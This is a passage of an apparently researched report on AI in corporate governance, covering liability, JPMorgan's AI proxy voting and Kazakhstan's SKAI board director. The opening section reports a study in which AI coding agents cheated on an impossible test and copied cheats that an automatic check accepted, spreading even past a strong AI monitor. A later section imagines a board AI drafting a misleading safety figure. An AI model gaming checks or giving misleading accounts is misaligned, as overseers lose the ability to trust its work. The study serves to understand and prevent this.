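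In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions and see whether the automatic check had accepted each one. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which made it an excellent monitor by the usual measure. Yet of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the team's record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated themselves. In another experiment, the record said that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the agent responsible. Punishing one person is supposed to deter others, but among these agents copying fell only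 from 96% to 68%.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission, and that it also shows agents a method that works. The second explanation would explain why rejection failed so often, since a rejected cheat still contains usable code. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about a cheat that carried no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the check had accepted the cheat.

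These results may not carry over to ordinary company work. All the tasks were programming problems with a test that no honest solution could pass, and most experiments used one OpenAI model. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always last. In networks of 256 agents, it spread on the first problem, but every agent followed the rules on the second.

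Still, impossible targets are a familiar cause of misconduct in companies. The bakery's purchasing agents might be required to show a safety certificate for every supplier when one supplier has none. If one agent fills in an old certificate number and the compliance system accepts it, others may do the same for their own suppliers, and the board would see a rising compliance rate. Even if the system catches the trick, some agents may learn it if it stays in a shared file. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. A director should probably ask about both measures before trusting a high detection rate.

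### Making the company answer

In the peanut case and the certificate case, a court might find no individual at fault. Company liability traditionally starts with a human wrong, such as an employee's negligence, which the law attributes to the company. If AI makes the decision and no human did anything wrong, the claim against the company fails too. Petrin prefers to rely less on individual fault and to give the company a direct duty to use AI safely, whoever made the mistake. A court would ask whether the business as a whole met an objective standard of care. Some American courts already do something similar when they combine the knowledge of several employees and treat it as the company's own.

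Managers would become stewards of the company's systems. Their legal accountability, if any, would depend mainly on whether they had put proper controls in place. Petrin expects AI to become so capable that insisting on a human decision-maker may no longer be wise.

This would clearly help the customer's family, who would not have to prove that a director had seen the alert or that the head of compliance had set the limit carelessly. They could argue that a bakery with a positive peanut test in its files should not have sold the bread as nut-free. The company also has far more money than any manager, although a thinly funded company may not have enough. Delaware's draft law for AI-managed companies makes that problem more pressing.

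Company liability provided compensation for the families of people who died in the 737 MAX crashes. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a federal criminal charge over the plane, including $500 million for the families. The oversight lawsuit brought them nothing, because its proceeds went to Boeing.

Domenica Lista, board secretary at the Italian defence company Leonardo, takes a stricter view of directors on the blog of ECGI, a corporate governance research institute. Lista argues that people who act on behalf of others may not hand their judgement to a system they neither understand nor supervise, and cites the $237.5 million as a sum "levied against directors". Insurers paid all of it, so the example shows how little the existing rules cost directors, even in a case about 346 deaths.

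Moving liability to the company would therefore weaken the financial deterrent on directors less than it seems to. The greater loss would be the scrutiny of directors that oversight suits can bring. In the Boeing case, shareholders searched the company's records, and a judge publicly described what named directors had allegedly neglected. Some directors may fear this more than a payment their insurers would cover, because they care about their reputations and their other board seats. If courts asked only whether the company had met its standard of care, they would have less reason to examine what each director knew.

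An American listed company must have a policy for recovering executives' bonuses if it later has to correct its accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. A company could extend this policy to serious safety failures, so that managers would lose part of their pay even if no one could show who had misjudged an alert. That would preserve some deterrence, but it might also punish managers for bad luck and tempt them to hide problems.

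Otherwise shareholders, who bear the cost when the company pays damages, would have to discipline the directors. They can vote out directors who let it happen, but only if they pay attention to how those directors performed.

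## JPMorgan's voting system: when shareholders also delegate to AI

Shareholders can discipline directors only if someone examines the directors' record before the vote. At large American companies, much of this work falls to asset managers, firms that invest other people's savings through funds and usually vote the funds' shares. They rarely attend shareholder meetings in person and instead vote by proxy, sending instructions in advance. In January 2026, news broke that J.P. Morgan Asset Management, which manages about $4.3 trillion, would use its own AI system to prepare its votes in the United States.

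### What JPMorgan changed

JPMorgan told staff in an internal memo that it no longer needed US data or recommendations from proxy advisers, the firms that research companies and advise investors how to vote. It would instead rely on Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that gathers and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings (Saini, 2026, *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US*, Reuters).

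Accounts differ on how much the tool does. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that it will give recommendations to portfolio managers, who choose a fund's investments. A memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Severs Ties With ISS and Glass Lewis* (2026), goes further and describes JPMorgan as relying on AI to "make voting decisions". J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes a smaller role, in which AI helps to assess filings, collect data and summarise research, and staff decide. JPMorgan knows best what it built, but it also has reasons to emphasise the role of its staff. The difference may matter less than it seems, because a summary can influence a vote almost as much as a recommendation can.

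JPMorgan also made the change more gradually than the headlines suggested. Its investment teams stopped seeing the advisers' recommendations in the 2025 season. On 1 April 2026 the company also stopped using the advisers' American research and data, except where it has a conflict of interest or a rule requires it to delegate.

J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) set out which steps people carry out. A committee of senior staff approves the voting policy each year. Some of its rules determine the vote unless someone overrides them. Votes on executive pay, mergers and contested elections are decided case by case. An employee called the proxy administrator chooses which of these to refer to portfolio managers and which to settle by comparison with similar past votes. Portfolio managers may vote their own clients' shares differently from their colleagues. The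 description of this process does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether the administrator reads a company's filing or only a summary of it.

Outside firms still transmit JPMorgan's votes, and they may decide some votes for index funds, which hold every stock in a market index. They may also decide votes where JPMorgan has a conflict of interest, for example because its bankers are advising the company holding the vote on how to resist an activist investor.

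In 2025 JPMorgan voted on 100,672 proposals at 10,182 meetings worldwide and opposed management about 10.5% of the time. Its stewardship team, which specialises in voting and talking to companies, had 31 members at the end of the year, which works out to more than 3,200 proposals per member. Portfolio managers and analysts share the work, and many proposals are routine, but a team of this size could not study every proposal closely, with or without AI.

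### How investors voted before

Investors began to depend on advisers partly because regulators told them that voting was a duty. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) traces this to a 1988 letter in which the US Labor Department said that pension managers must vote in savers' interests. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where Daly heads the investment management division, adopted a similar principle in 2003. Managers gradually concluded that they should vote on everything, and buying advice was the cheapest way to do it. According to *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026), two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, now have more than 90% of the American market.

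The adviser's online platform fills in the ballot before the investor looks at it. The investor can then change the votes or let the platform submit them automatically. Critics call it robo-voting when an investor always follows the adviser this way.

In *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, Matsusaka and Shu studied 65 million votes by American mutual funds. They counted a fund family (all the funds one company runs) as a robo-voter if at least 99% of its votes matched its adviser's recommendations or, in some cases, management's. About a third of families met that test in 2021, but they were mostly small and cast only about 2% of votes. Their combined votes exceeded the winning margin in fewer than 2% of elections.

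Lux and colleagues cite a figure that sounds more alarming. The law professor Paul Rose found that 114 institutional investors, with $5 trillion between them, voted in line with one of the two advisers at least 99.5% of the time in 2020. But that sum covers everything they managed, so it gives little indication of how many votes they had at any one company. Matsusaka and Shu, however, left out pension funds, which they suspect robo-vote a good deal. Close votes are also often the ones that matter, and nearly a quarter of shareholder proposals in the late 2010s passed or failed by ten percentage points or less.

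Many investors also automate their own voting policies. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) reports that about 80% of the funds using Glass Lewis's platform had given it custom rules, which the adviser applied to each ballot. A fund might, for instance, tell it to oppose any director who sits on too many boards. On average, the custom recommendations differed from Glass Lewis's standard ones on more than 20% of ballots. A fund can therefore depart from its adviser's standard recommendations hundreds of times a year without anybody at the fund reading a proposal. Studies that identify automatic voting only by agreement with those recommendations will miss these votes.

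Advisers seem to influence many investors who are not strict robo-voters. In research that Lux and colleagues cite, 713 institutions voted 95.3% of their shares for executive pay when ISS supported it, and 67.6% when ISS opposed it. Some of this gap must come from bad pay plans that investors would have rejected anyway. To separate the two effects, Lux and colleagues point to small individual investors, who mostly don't see ISS's advice. When ISS opposed management, support fell by 50.7 percentage points among institutions and 1.8 among individuals. This suggests that ISS's advice influences institutions, but individuals may simply have spent less time on the proposals.

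### The 2026 voting season

If AI had weakened the advisers, investors should have followed their advice less in 2026. Carter, Carlock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Staying Alive* by comparing average support for proposals that ISS backed with average support for those it opposed. They used votes from meetings that large American companies in the S&P 500 held in the first half of the year.

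| Type of vote | Gap in support, 2025 | Gap in support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | 26 points | 28 points |
| Shareholder proposals on social issues | 18 points | 24 points |
| Shareholder proposals on governance | 35 points | 23 points |
| Uncontested director elections | 13.3 points | 12.6 points |

Carter and colleagues conclude that ISS's influence has not waned. The figures are consistent with that, but they are a poor test of JPMorgan's system. JPMorgan's teams had already stopped seeing ISS's recommendations in 2025, so comparing 2025 with 2026 doesn't measure the effect of that change. ISS also backed 66% of governance proposals in 2026, up from 55%, including some with little appeal to other investors, which could explain the smaller gap.

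Randall (2026) reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* that support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9%, its highest level in recent years, while the number of proposals continued to fall. This rise cannot be credited to AI either, because weaker proposals may have dropped out.

### Other investors and the advisers

Three weeks after JPMorgan, Wells Fargo (2026) announced that its wealth management arm would vote under its own policy, using technology from Broadridge, a company that processes shareholder votes. Romanek points out in *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* that the change does not cover the mutual funds Wells Fargo used to run, because Allspring Global Investments now manages those funds and casts their votes.

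Broadridge is also developing an AI platform for investors that cannot build their own. It extracts data from companies' filings several weeks before the advisers usually deliver theirs, and Broadridge reports 95% accuracy before anyone checks the results. If that means 95% of individual facts are right, a vote that depends on 20 facts has about a 64% chance of involving at least one error (1 − 0.95²⁰, if errors are independent). Most such errors would probably not change the vote, but people still need to check the data.

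The advisers have responded by selling more tailored advice. ISS applied about 480 custom policies in 2025, and Glass Lewis will stop issuing a single standard recommendation from the 2027 season. Paul, Weiss expects both firms to end up administering policies that their clients write. AI suits this work because it can apply hundreds of policies to the same filing at little extra cost, so an adviser may come to differ little from a software supplier.

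### A contested election, step by step

Most directors stand unopposed, but in a contested election an activist investor proposes rival candidates and both sides campaign for votes. JPMorgan voted in one in 2025 at Phillips 66, an American energy company, where an activist wanted four board seats and a break-up of the business. JPMorgan's staff met both sides and read their campaign material. They concluded that the refineries had performed badly but doubted the case for a break-up, so they backed only two of the activist's candidates. Two of the four won seats, including one JPMorgan supported.

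Suppose that after the customer with the peanut allergy dies, an activist proposes a food-safety expert to replace the director who chairs the bakery chain's safety committee. Other shareholders cast 38 million votes for the current director and 36 million for the expert. One asset manager holds the remaining 6 million votes, so it will decide the result.

The board's AI adviser drafts a letter to shareholders with the sentence "Staff investigated 96% of safety alerts within a week." The figure is accurate but counts only the alerts that reached staff. The monitoring system filed every alert scoring below 50, including the one about peanut traces, without telling anyone. The directors recognise the figure from their quarterly reports and approve the letter.

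The asset manager's AI system reads the letter and the activist's reply. It records the 96% figure and compares it with the manager's policy of supporting current directors unless they have seriously failed in their oversight. The activist says the board ignored food safety, but without access to the company's logs, it cannot show what the figure excludes. The system's summary describes the death as tragic, the monitoring as strong and the activist's claim as unsupported. The current director wins by 44 million votes to 36 million if the manager's staff accept the summary, but the expert wins by 42 million to 38 million if they reject it.

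Neither system has made anything up, and several people could still have changed the result.

| Stage | Who could object | Why they might not |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the board's letter | The head of compliance, who set the limit of 50 | Nobody shows her the draft |
| The board approves it | Any director who asks what counts as an alert | The figure is familiar |
| The activist replies | The activist, who can challenge the figure publicly | The logs are private |
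| AI summarises both sides for the investor | The proxy administrator, who can pass the vote to portfolio managers | The summary makes the decision look easy |
| The investor decides | A portfolio manager, who can question the directors or vote differently from colleagues | She has dozens of other votes that week |
| The investor publishes its votes | Clients, who can ask for reasons or move their money | The director already has the seat |

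The best opportunity is probably a meeting between the portfolio manager and the board, like those JPMorgan held over Phillips 66. Simply asking "96% of what?" could expose the problem. An AI system could ask this too if someone had told it to look for undefined percentages, but a person at the company would still have to answer honestly.

The board could also tailor its letter to JPMorgan's AI system. JPMorgan publishes its voting guidelines, so a company could give them to its own AI system and have it revise the letter until a simulated investor approves. Companies have long tailored their arguments to ISS's policies, but AI would let them test hundreds of drafts overnight, much as Kirin's managers can rehearse proposals with CoreMate.

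### Less power for the advisers, or less scrutiny of directors

Supporters of the change can point to real problems with the old system. ISS sells consulting to some of the companies it assesses. Lux and colleagues describe a study which found that ISS became tougher on its likely consulting clients, relative to other companies, after Glass Lewis began covering them too. This suggests ISS had been favoring those clients. Standard recommendations also give the same advice to investors with different views. In 2024 AtriCure, a medical device company, asked shareholders to approve exculpation for its officers. ISS supported the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it, though both had the same facts. If AI makes it cheap for investors to apply their own policies, they don't need to adopt either firm's opinion.

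Automation may even improve scrutiny of contentious votes. Hu and colleagues found that funds with custom policies voted by hand less often on routine matters but increased their manual voting more sharply when a meeting was contentious. Their voting data cover 2011 to 2017, before today's AI, but the same could happen at JPMorgan if staff put the time they save into contested elections.

However, the asset manager replaces the adviser's policy with its own, although the money belongs to savers. JPMorgan acknowledges that it cannot always reconcile its view with those of individual clients. It also has a large concentration of private influence itself. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of its parent bank, has attacked the advisers for years, and they have recommended votes against his pay and against his also serving as chairman. That doesn't show the asset managers acted for his benefit,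 and they treat votes on the bank's own shares as a conflict of interest. But a manager owned by a bank has commercial ties to many of the companies whose directors it judges.

The opposing view is that shareholders who delegate to AI stop acting as the forum that is supposed to question directors and judge their reasons. If one AI system writes the board's reasons and another reads them, the company still counts the votes, but perhaps no shareholder has considered whether the director did her job.

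Private AI analysis also makes mistakes harder to correct. When an adviser opposes a company, the company's managers can usually find out why and reply. Between 2016 and 2018, companies made 107 public filings that disputed advisers' work, though investors' representatives say most of the alleged errors were disagreements about method. If an investor's own system misreads a filing, the company may never know. The mistake does less damage because it affects one investor's votes instead of those of a thousand clients, but it can last for years.

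The SEC has not settled what it expects of investors. Daly has called AI a "compelling opportunity" for managers with large portfolios, but said that systems able to carry out their own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026). He has also questioned routinely following an adviser's standard recommendations without independent analysis (Mayer Brown, 2026). Routinely accepting the output of one's own software seems no better.

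Daly also suggested that managers vote less. Dechert's *SEC’s Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) quotes him as saying, in remarks about index funds and similar strategies, that "[n]ot voting makes sense in many situations". Directors would then answer to fewer shareholders, but anyone could at least see how many shares went unvoted, whereas an automatic vote looks the same as a considered one. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that in 2025 about a third of the votes cast at the bank Goldman Sachs opposed $80 million in bonuses for its two top executives, and that holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote.

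Shareholder voting was probably already a weaker forum for accountability than the claim that AI empties it implies. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026) reports that large American fund managers backed management's proposals 95.6% of the time on average in 2025, and many votes were automatic long before Proxy IQ. For routine proposals, replacing an adviser's policy with the investor's own does little harm and may help. The danger is in contested votes, and in important votes that a summary makes look routine, which the proxy administrator may then never pass on. An asset manager could measure that risk by having staff decide a random sample of votes from the original filings, without seeing the AI's summary, and could publish how often they reached a different decision.

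## SKAI: an AI system with a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund

At JPMorgan, AI helps prepare votes, but the company says its staff decide how to vote. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has gone further and given an AI system called SKAI a seat and a vote on its board of directors. The Kazakh government is the fund's only shareholder, so the fund lacks the outside shareholders who could, at least in principle, discipline an American board.

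The fund holds the state's stakes in oil and gas, uranium mining, railways, electricity and telecommunications. The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna* puts these assets at about $88 billion at the end of 2025. The prime minister chairs the board. The government elects the directors, appoints the chief executive and can remove any of them early.

### The appointment

The government elected SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, to the board on 26 September 2025. A day earlier, it had removed an assistant to the president, which left six directors, according to the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). SKAI became the seventh. Another presidential official joined in December and left in March 2026, and a third took the seat in April. Since then, the board has had eight members, SKAI and seven humans.

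On 2 October the fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced it as an independent "digital" director, the first in the region to have a vote. The chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, called the appointment "a quantum leap". Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) reported that SKAI's vote covers strategic and financial decisions.

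The fund has described SKAI's seat inconsistently. It notified the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, meaning one without close ties to the company or its owner. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists eight members, four of them independent, and SKAI is not one of those four.

### What it runs on and what it reported

SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and draws on the board's decisions since 2008, laws and internal rules, and other documents from the fund's archive. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio, so the data stay in the country. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, the fund is also building AI assistants for procurement, finance, investments and four other areas, and plans to combine them into a single assistant, also called SKAI. Managers and the board would then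 use systems from the same family, much as executives and directors do at Lloyds.

SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov reminded directors of earlier instructions to buy more from Kazakh producers. SKAI then reported that such purchases had risen by 75% in nine months, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. It also forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its plan for the year. The forecast included a purchase of locomotives from a local manufacturer owned by the American company Wabtec.

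Managers usually supply figures like these, and independent directors are supposed to question them. The fund had reportedly signed 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The 414 is probably a misprint, because 516 producers cannot have signed only 414 contracts unless some of them shared one, and the average contract would have shrunk from almost a billion tenge to about 100 million. The government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, gives the same number. The mistake could have come from SKAI, from the data or from a press office. Neither account mentions a director asking about it, or about how much the forecast depended on the locomotives.

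Zhakupov said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at this meeting, according to Birchall. Neither official account says how it voted, whether any director disagreed with it, or what reasons it gave. Both credit the system's accuracy and independence with greatly reducing human influence on the board's work and making governance more transparent. Publishing SKAI's votes and reasons would be an easy way to support the transparency claim.

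### The legal conflict

Kazakhstan has a natural-person rule like Delaware's. Samruk-Kazyna is a joint-stock company, and Article 54(1) of the law on such companies provides that "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person." An association of minority shareholders asked the fund how SKAI's appointment fitted this rule. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), a note by a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, describes the fund's reply. The fund has its own law, which says that its board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. The fund interprets this to mean that the government, as sole shareholder, may elect whomever it likes.

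The fund's argument has some basis, since a special law can override a general one, but under the fund's law the joint-stock company law applies unless the fund's law provides otherwise, and the fund's law has no rule about who is eligible to be a director. Ospanov points out that the provision the fund cites covers only who elects the directors. Similarly, a constitution that lets citizens elect a parliament does not abolish the minimum age for candidates. If the fund were right, the government could presumably also elect a company to the board, which ordinary Kazakh company law does not allow.

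The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, Birchall reports. SKAI still kept its seat. In June 2026 Kazakhstan's state railway company, which the fund owns, filed a draft document for a share listing in Hong Kong. The document's chapter on the fund, *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis" meant to improve transparency and decision-making.

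Calling the seat a pilot does not resolve the conflict, because Article 54(1) as Ospanov quotes it has no exception for trials. "Additional" could mean that SKAI sits alongside the legal board without belonging to it, but other documents suggest that it is a member. After the latest human director joined, the stock exchange KASE announced in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) that the board "consists of eight people", a total that includes SKAI.

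### Casting and counting a machine's vote

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records 21 board meetings in 2025, of which 16 were absentee votes, where directors send in ballots without meeting. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings that followed its election. The only explanation for absences is a general note about "objective reasons". Perhaps SKAI missed the one meeting because the board voted before the system was ready. Because the board met in person only five times that year, at least one of SKAI's six meetings must have been an absentee vote.

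Somebody presumably had to submit that ballot. Ospanov asks whether another person would sign it, since the law forbids directors to delegate their functions to others. The employee who signs could reasonably be seen as a clerk recording the system's answer if the fund fixes the documents and the question in advance and keeps a log. That view is much less convincing if she picks the documents and words the question. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different attempts, so she could run the system again after an unwelcome answer, in which case she would in effect be voting herself without having been elected.

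An absentee vote is valid only if enough ballots arrive on time to form a quorum, the minimum number of directors needed for a decision. Suppose the fund's quorum is half the board, and four of eight ballots arrive, including SKAI's. The decision is then valid only if SKAI counts toward the quorum, because the other three directors are less than half of a board of either seven or eight. Such cases are likely to be rare, because five of the six human directors who served throughout 2025 took part in every meeting and the sixth missed only two.

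SKAI's effect on the result depends on how the human directors split. The board decides by simple majority, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Committees of the Board of Directors*. The table is based on the assumption that a tied proposal fails and that the chairman has no extra vote to break ties.

| Votes of the seven human directors | SKAI's vote | Result if SKAI counts | Result if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
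| 5 for, 2 against | Against | Passes 5–3 | Passes 5–2 |
| 4 for, 3 against | Against | Fails 4–4 | Passes 4–3 |
| 3 for, 4 against | For | Fails 4–4 | Fails 3–4 |
| 3 for, 3 against, 1 not voting | For | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–3 |

When all eight members vote, SKAI can create a tie and so block a proposal that a majority of the human directors support. It can break a tie among them only if one of them is absent or abstains, because seven human votes cannot split evenly. This may happen fairly regularly, because the fund does not let directors vote on matters in which they have a conflict of interest.

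SKAI could also have cast the deciding vote at every meeting it attended in 2025 if the six human directors had split evenly. Only those six were in office until 20 December, and a seventh, who joined that day, took part in none of the three remaining meetings. Boards rarely split evenly, and there is no public sign that this one did.

The third row would change if the chairman had a casting vote. Suppose the prime minister, who is the chairman, and two other directors support a proposal, and the other four human directors oppose it. If SKAI supports it too, the vote is tied 4–4, and the prime minister's casting vote passes the proposal against a majority of the human directors. Without SKAI, he would need a fourth human vote.

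### Who could challenge a decision

If SKAI's part in a decision was unlawful, someone would still have to go to court. Ospanov describes two routes under Article 58 of the joint-stock company law. A director who voted against a decision, or did not take part, can challenge it if the board broke the procedures in the law or the company's charter. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that harms the company or the shareholder.

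Neither route is promising. A director who sued would be challenging an arrangement made by the government, which elected him and can remove him. SKAI might vote against an unlawful proposal, but it cannot sue because it has no legal personality. The only shareholder is the government, which created the problem. Minority shareholders in the fund's listed subsidiaries own no shares in the fund, so they could write to the fund about SKAI but cannot use the shareholders' route against its board.

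Outsiders nevertheless have money at stake. The board decides on share sales, on purchases of 10% or more of another company, and on borrowing equal to at least 1% of the fund's equity. Ospanov therefore suggests that investors ask for written promises that they will be compensated if a court annuls a decision because SKAI took part. They may also want official confirmation that such decisions are lawful.

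One reason for such caution is that the government, if it came to regret a deal, could conceivably argue as shareholder that the board had approved the deal unlawfully. A court might well refuse to let the government benefit from having appointed SKAI, particularly if the deal would have passed without SKAI's vote. A foreign company investing hundreds of millions of dollars would probably still prefer a written promise.

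### What the vote adds

Unlike an AI adviser, SKAI can vote against a proposal when the other directors ignore its objections, and it must take a position on every item. If the fund recorded these positions with reasons, an auditor could later see which warnings the human directors had overruled. This record could be valuable for a state-owned company under pressure to approve politically favoured projects.

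The fund could publish an AI adviser's recommendation beside every decision and require directors to explain any rejection, without giving the system a vote. A vote adds something only when the human directors are almost evenly divided, and its value then depends on the system being independent.

SKAI's independence is doubtful because the government chose it, the fund develops the software around it, and a company in the fund's portfolio runs the hardware. Even without manipulation, a system that learns what is normal from the board's own decisions since 2008 may approve what earlier boards approved. SKAI also cannot declare a conflict of interest, as human directors must. If the board had to approve a large contract with Kazakhtelecom, somebody else would have to decide whether SKAI should abstain.

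The government gains little power from the vote, because it can already replace any director who opposes it. The chief executive and his staff could gain more if they maintain the system and supply its documents. The chief executive already has a seat on the board that is supposed to supervise them, and they would also have some influence over a second member. Both groups also gain the appearance of agreement from an objective outsider. Fergana, a Central Asian news agency, asked whether the appointment would help the fund or was simply a publicity stunt.

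A tie among the human directors is the worst case for accountability. Suppose three directors approve a bad investment, three oppose it, and SKAI's vote carries it. Each of the three supporters can truthfully say that the investment would have failed to pass without SKAI. Nobody can question SKAI about its motives or make it bear a loss. The government, as shareholder, would have to blame the three supporters, the people who configured the system, or itself for electing SKAI.

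### Two earlier boardroom machines

Vital, the Hong Kong algorithm whose near-veto interested the Australian judge Andrew Bell, had much less formal authority than SKAI. Newspapers reported in 2014 that Deep Knowledge Ventures had given Vital a vote on investments, but it was never a director under Hong Kong law, according to Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom*. A collaborator of the firm conceded that Vital was not yet what one would call AI. Calling it the "world's first artificial intelligence company director" was therefore largely publicity, although the firm did use Vital's analysis when it invested in two drug-research companies.

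Aiden Insight came ten years later, at International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi. The technology company G42 built it with Microsoft. Dunshee (2024), in *AI & Boards*, describes it as a non-voting observer that attends board meetings, analyses data and risks, and monitors compliance. It can offer the board most of what SKAI offers without anyone having to sign a ballot for it or work out whether it counts towards a quorum. If directors follow bad advice from it, they are still the only people who made the decision.

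### Tokayev's criticism of the fund

On 11 November 2026 Kazakhstan's National Security Committee detained Zhakupov, the chief executive who had introduced SKAI, and Yelzhas Otynshiyev, the head of the state railway, on suspicion of corruption. The committee confirmed the detentions the next day, according to Radio Azattyk's *В Казахстане по подозрению в коррупции задержали главу «Самрук-Казына» и железнодорожной компании*. Tokayev then said there was large-scale corruption in state companies, Kommersant reported in *Токаев заявил о масштабной коррупции в госкомпаниях Казахстана* (2026).

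On 1 December Tokayev criticised how the fund is run. According to *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»*, a report in the regional newspaper Aq Zhaiyq, he complained that management posts kept multiplying and that seats on the boards of the fund's subsidiaries had become paid posts with little real work. He dismissed an earlier reform as cosmetic. Citing the state auditors, he said the fund had simply deleted missed targets from its development plan. He also recalled that 15 years earlier its managers had secured a legal ban on members of parliament even asking about its work, which removed what Bovens calls a forum.

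Tokayev ordered the government to assess the fund's senior managers and the heads of its subsidiaries by 31 March 2027, and to draw up reforms within a month, according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*. He also said that AI must not become a "toy", but he was talking about its use in industry and farming.

Neither of Aq Zhaiyq's reports mentions SKAI, so they give no reason to think that the system overlooked corruption or helped to conceal or expose it. Most of Tokayev's complaints concern practices much older than SKAI.

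The deleted targets do show a limit of any system in SKAI's position. At its first meeting, SKAI compared purchases with the plan for the year. If managers remove the targets they expect to miss, a comparison with the current plan will look good even if the software is accurate. SKAI's archive might contain the older targets, but somebody would have to ask it to look for them.

As Aq Zhaiyq describes it, the review covers the managers but not the fund's own board, which supervised them. The prime minister chairs that board and heads the government that will carry out the review.

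## The case for and against AI systems as full directors

Kazakhstan's government gave SKAI its seat despite a law that reserves board seats for human beings. Several American legal scholars would rather change such laws so that shareholders could elect an AI system that lawfully votes and owes duties to the company. An AI system could be a director if legislatures allowed it and the technology were capable enough. Whether it should be one depends mostly on who would explain a bad decision and pay for it.

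### The natural-person rule

The Delaware Code requires every director to "be a natural person", and *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC* finds the same rule in California and Nevada. The Government of Canada's *Canada Business Corporations Act* (2018) disqualifies anyone "who is not an individual". India's Companies Act requires a board "consisting of individuals", according to the Income Tax Department's *Company to have Board of Directors* (2013). Other parts of the Indian act are also written for human beings. Bar and Bench's *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?* notes that at least one director must spend 182 days in India, and that directors need a number they can get only through the national identity system.

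Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, a company needs only one human director, and the others can be companies. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule that would require every director to be human unless regulations made an exception. By August 2026 ministers had brought that rule into force only for limited purposes, although the Bar and Bench article treats it as binding. *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*, a plan for the reforms by the company registrar, Companies House, would let a British company keep a seat on another company's board if all its own directors are human and have verified their identities. The law firm RWK Goodman (2026) reported in March that this restriction had no fixed start date.

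An AI system cannot use the British exception directly, because it is not a legal person. It would need a company around it, which Kelley (2026), in *Codifying Command*, calls a "wrapper". Kelley suggests two other ways to involve AI in board decisions under existing law: a power of attorney, and bylaws that delegate decisions to the system. None of these would get an AI system a seat in Delaware, where directors must be natural persons and a wrapper company is not one. The bylaw route also looks doubtful there because Delaware's statute lets a company's charter, rather than its bylaws, transfer the board's powers to some other "person or persons". A charter could perhaps transfer them to a wrapper company, which would then take on the board's duties as well. Kelley regards these routes as stopgaps and wants the law to let AI vote beside human directors.

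Legislatures can go much further. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes a bill that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has introduced to create a "non-human corporation". Such a corporation could own property, hire workers and sue in court without any human shareholder. So, legally, an AI system could be a director if a parliament passed a law that said so.

### Suing a director that is not human

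Henderson and Bainbridge (2013), in *Boards-R-Us*, argued against the rule that directors must be natural persons, for reasons unrelated to AI. They proposed letting a firm, which they call a board service provider, supply a company's whole board. Shareholders would elect the provider as they now elect individuals. When the company faced a decision, the chief executive would meet a contact person at the provider, who would bring in any specialists needed. The provider would charge an annual fee and would be the defendant in any suit for breach of its duties.

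In a post about the paper, Henderson compares the rule that directors must be natural persons to a law forcing every lawyer to practise alone. Clients would object to such a law, because a firm can pool expertise, spread risk and build a reputation worth protecting. Henderson thinks managers dominate boards largely because each director works part-time and without a firm.

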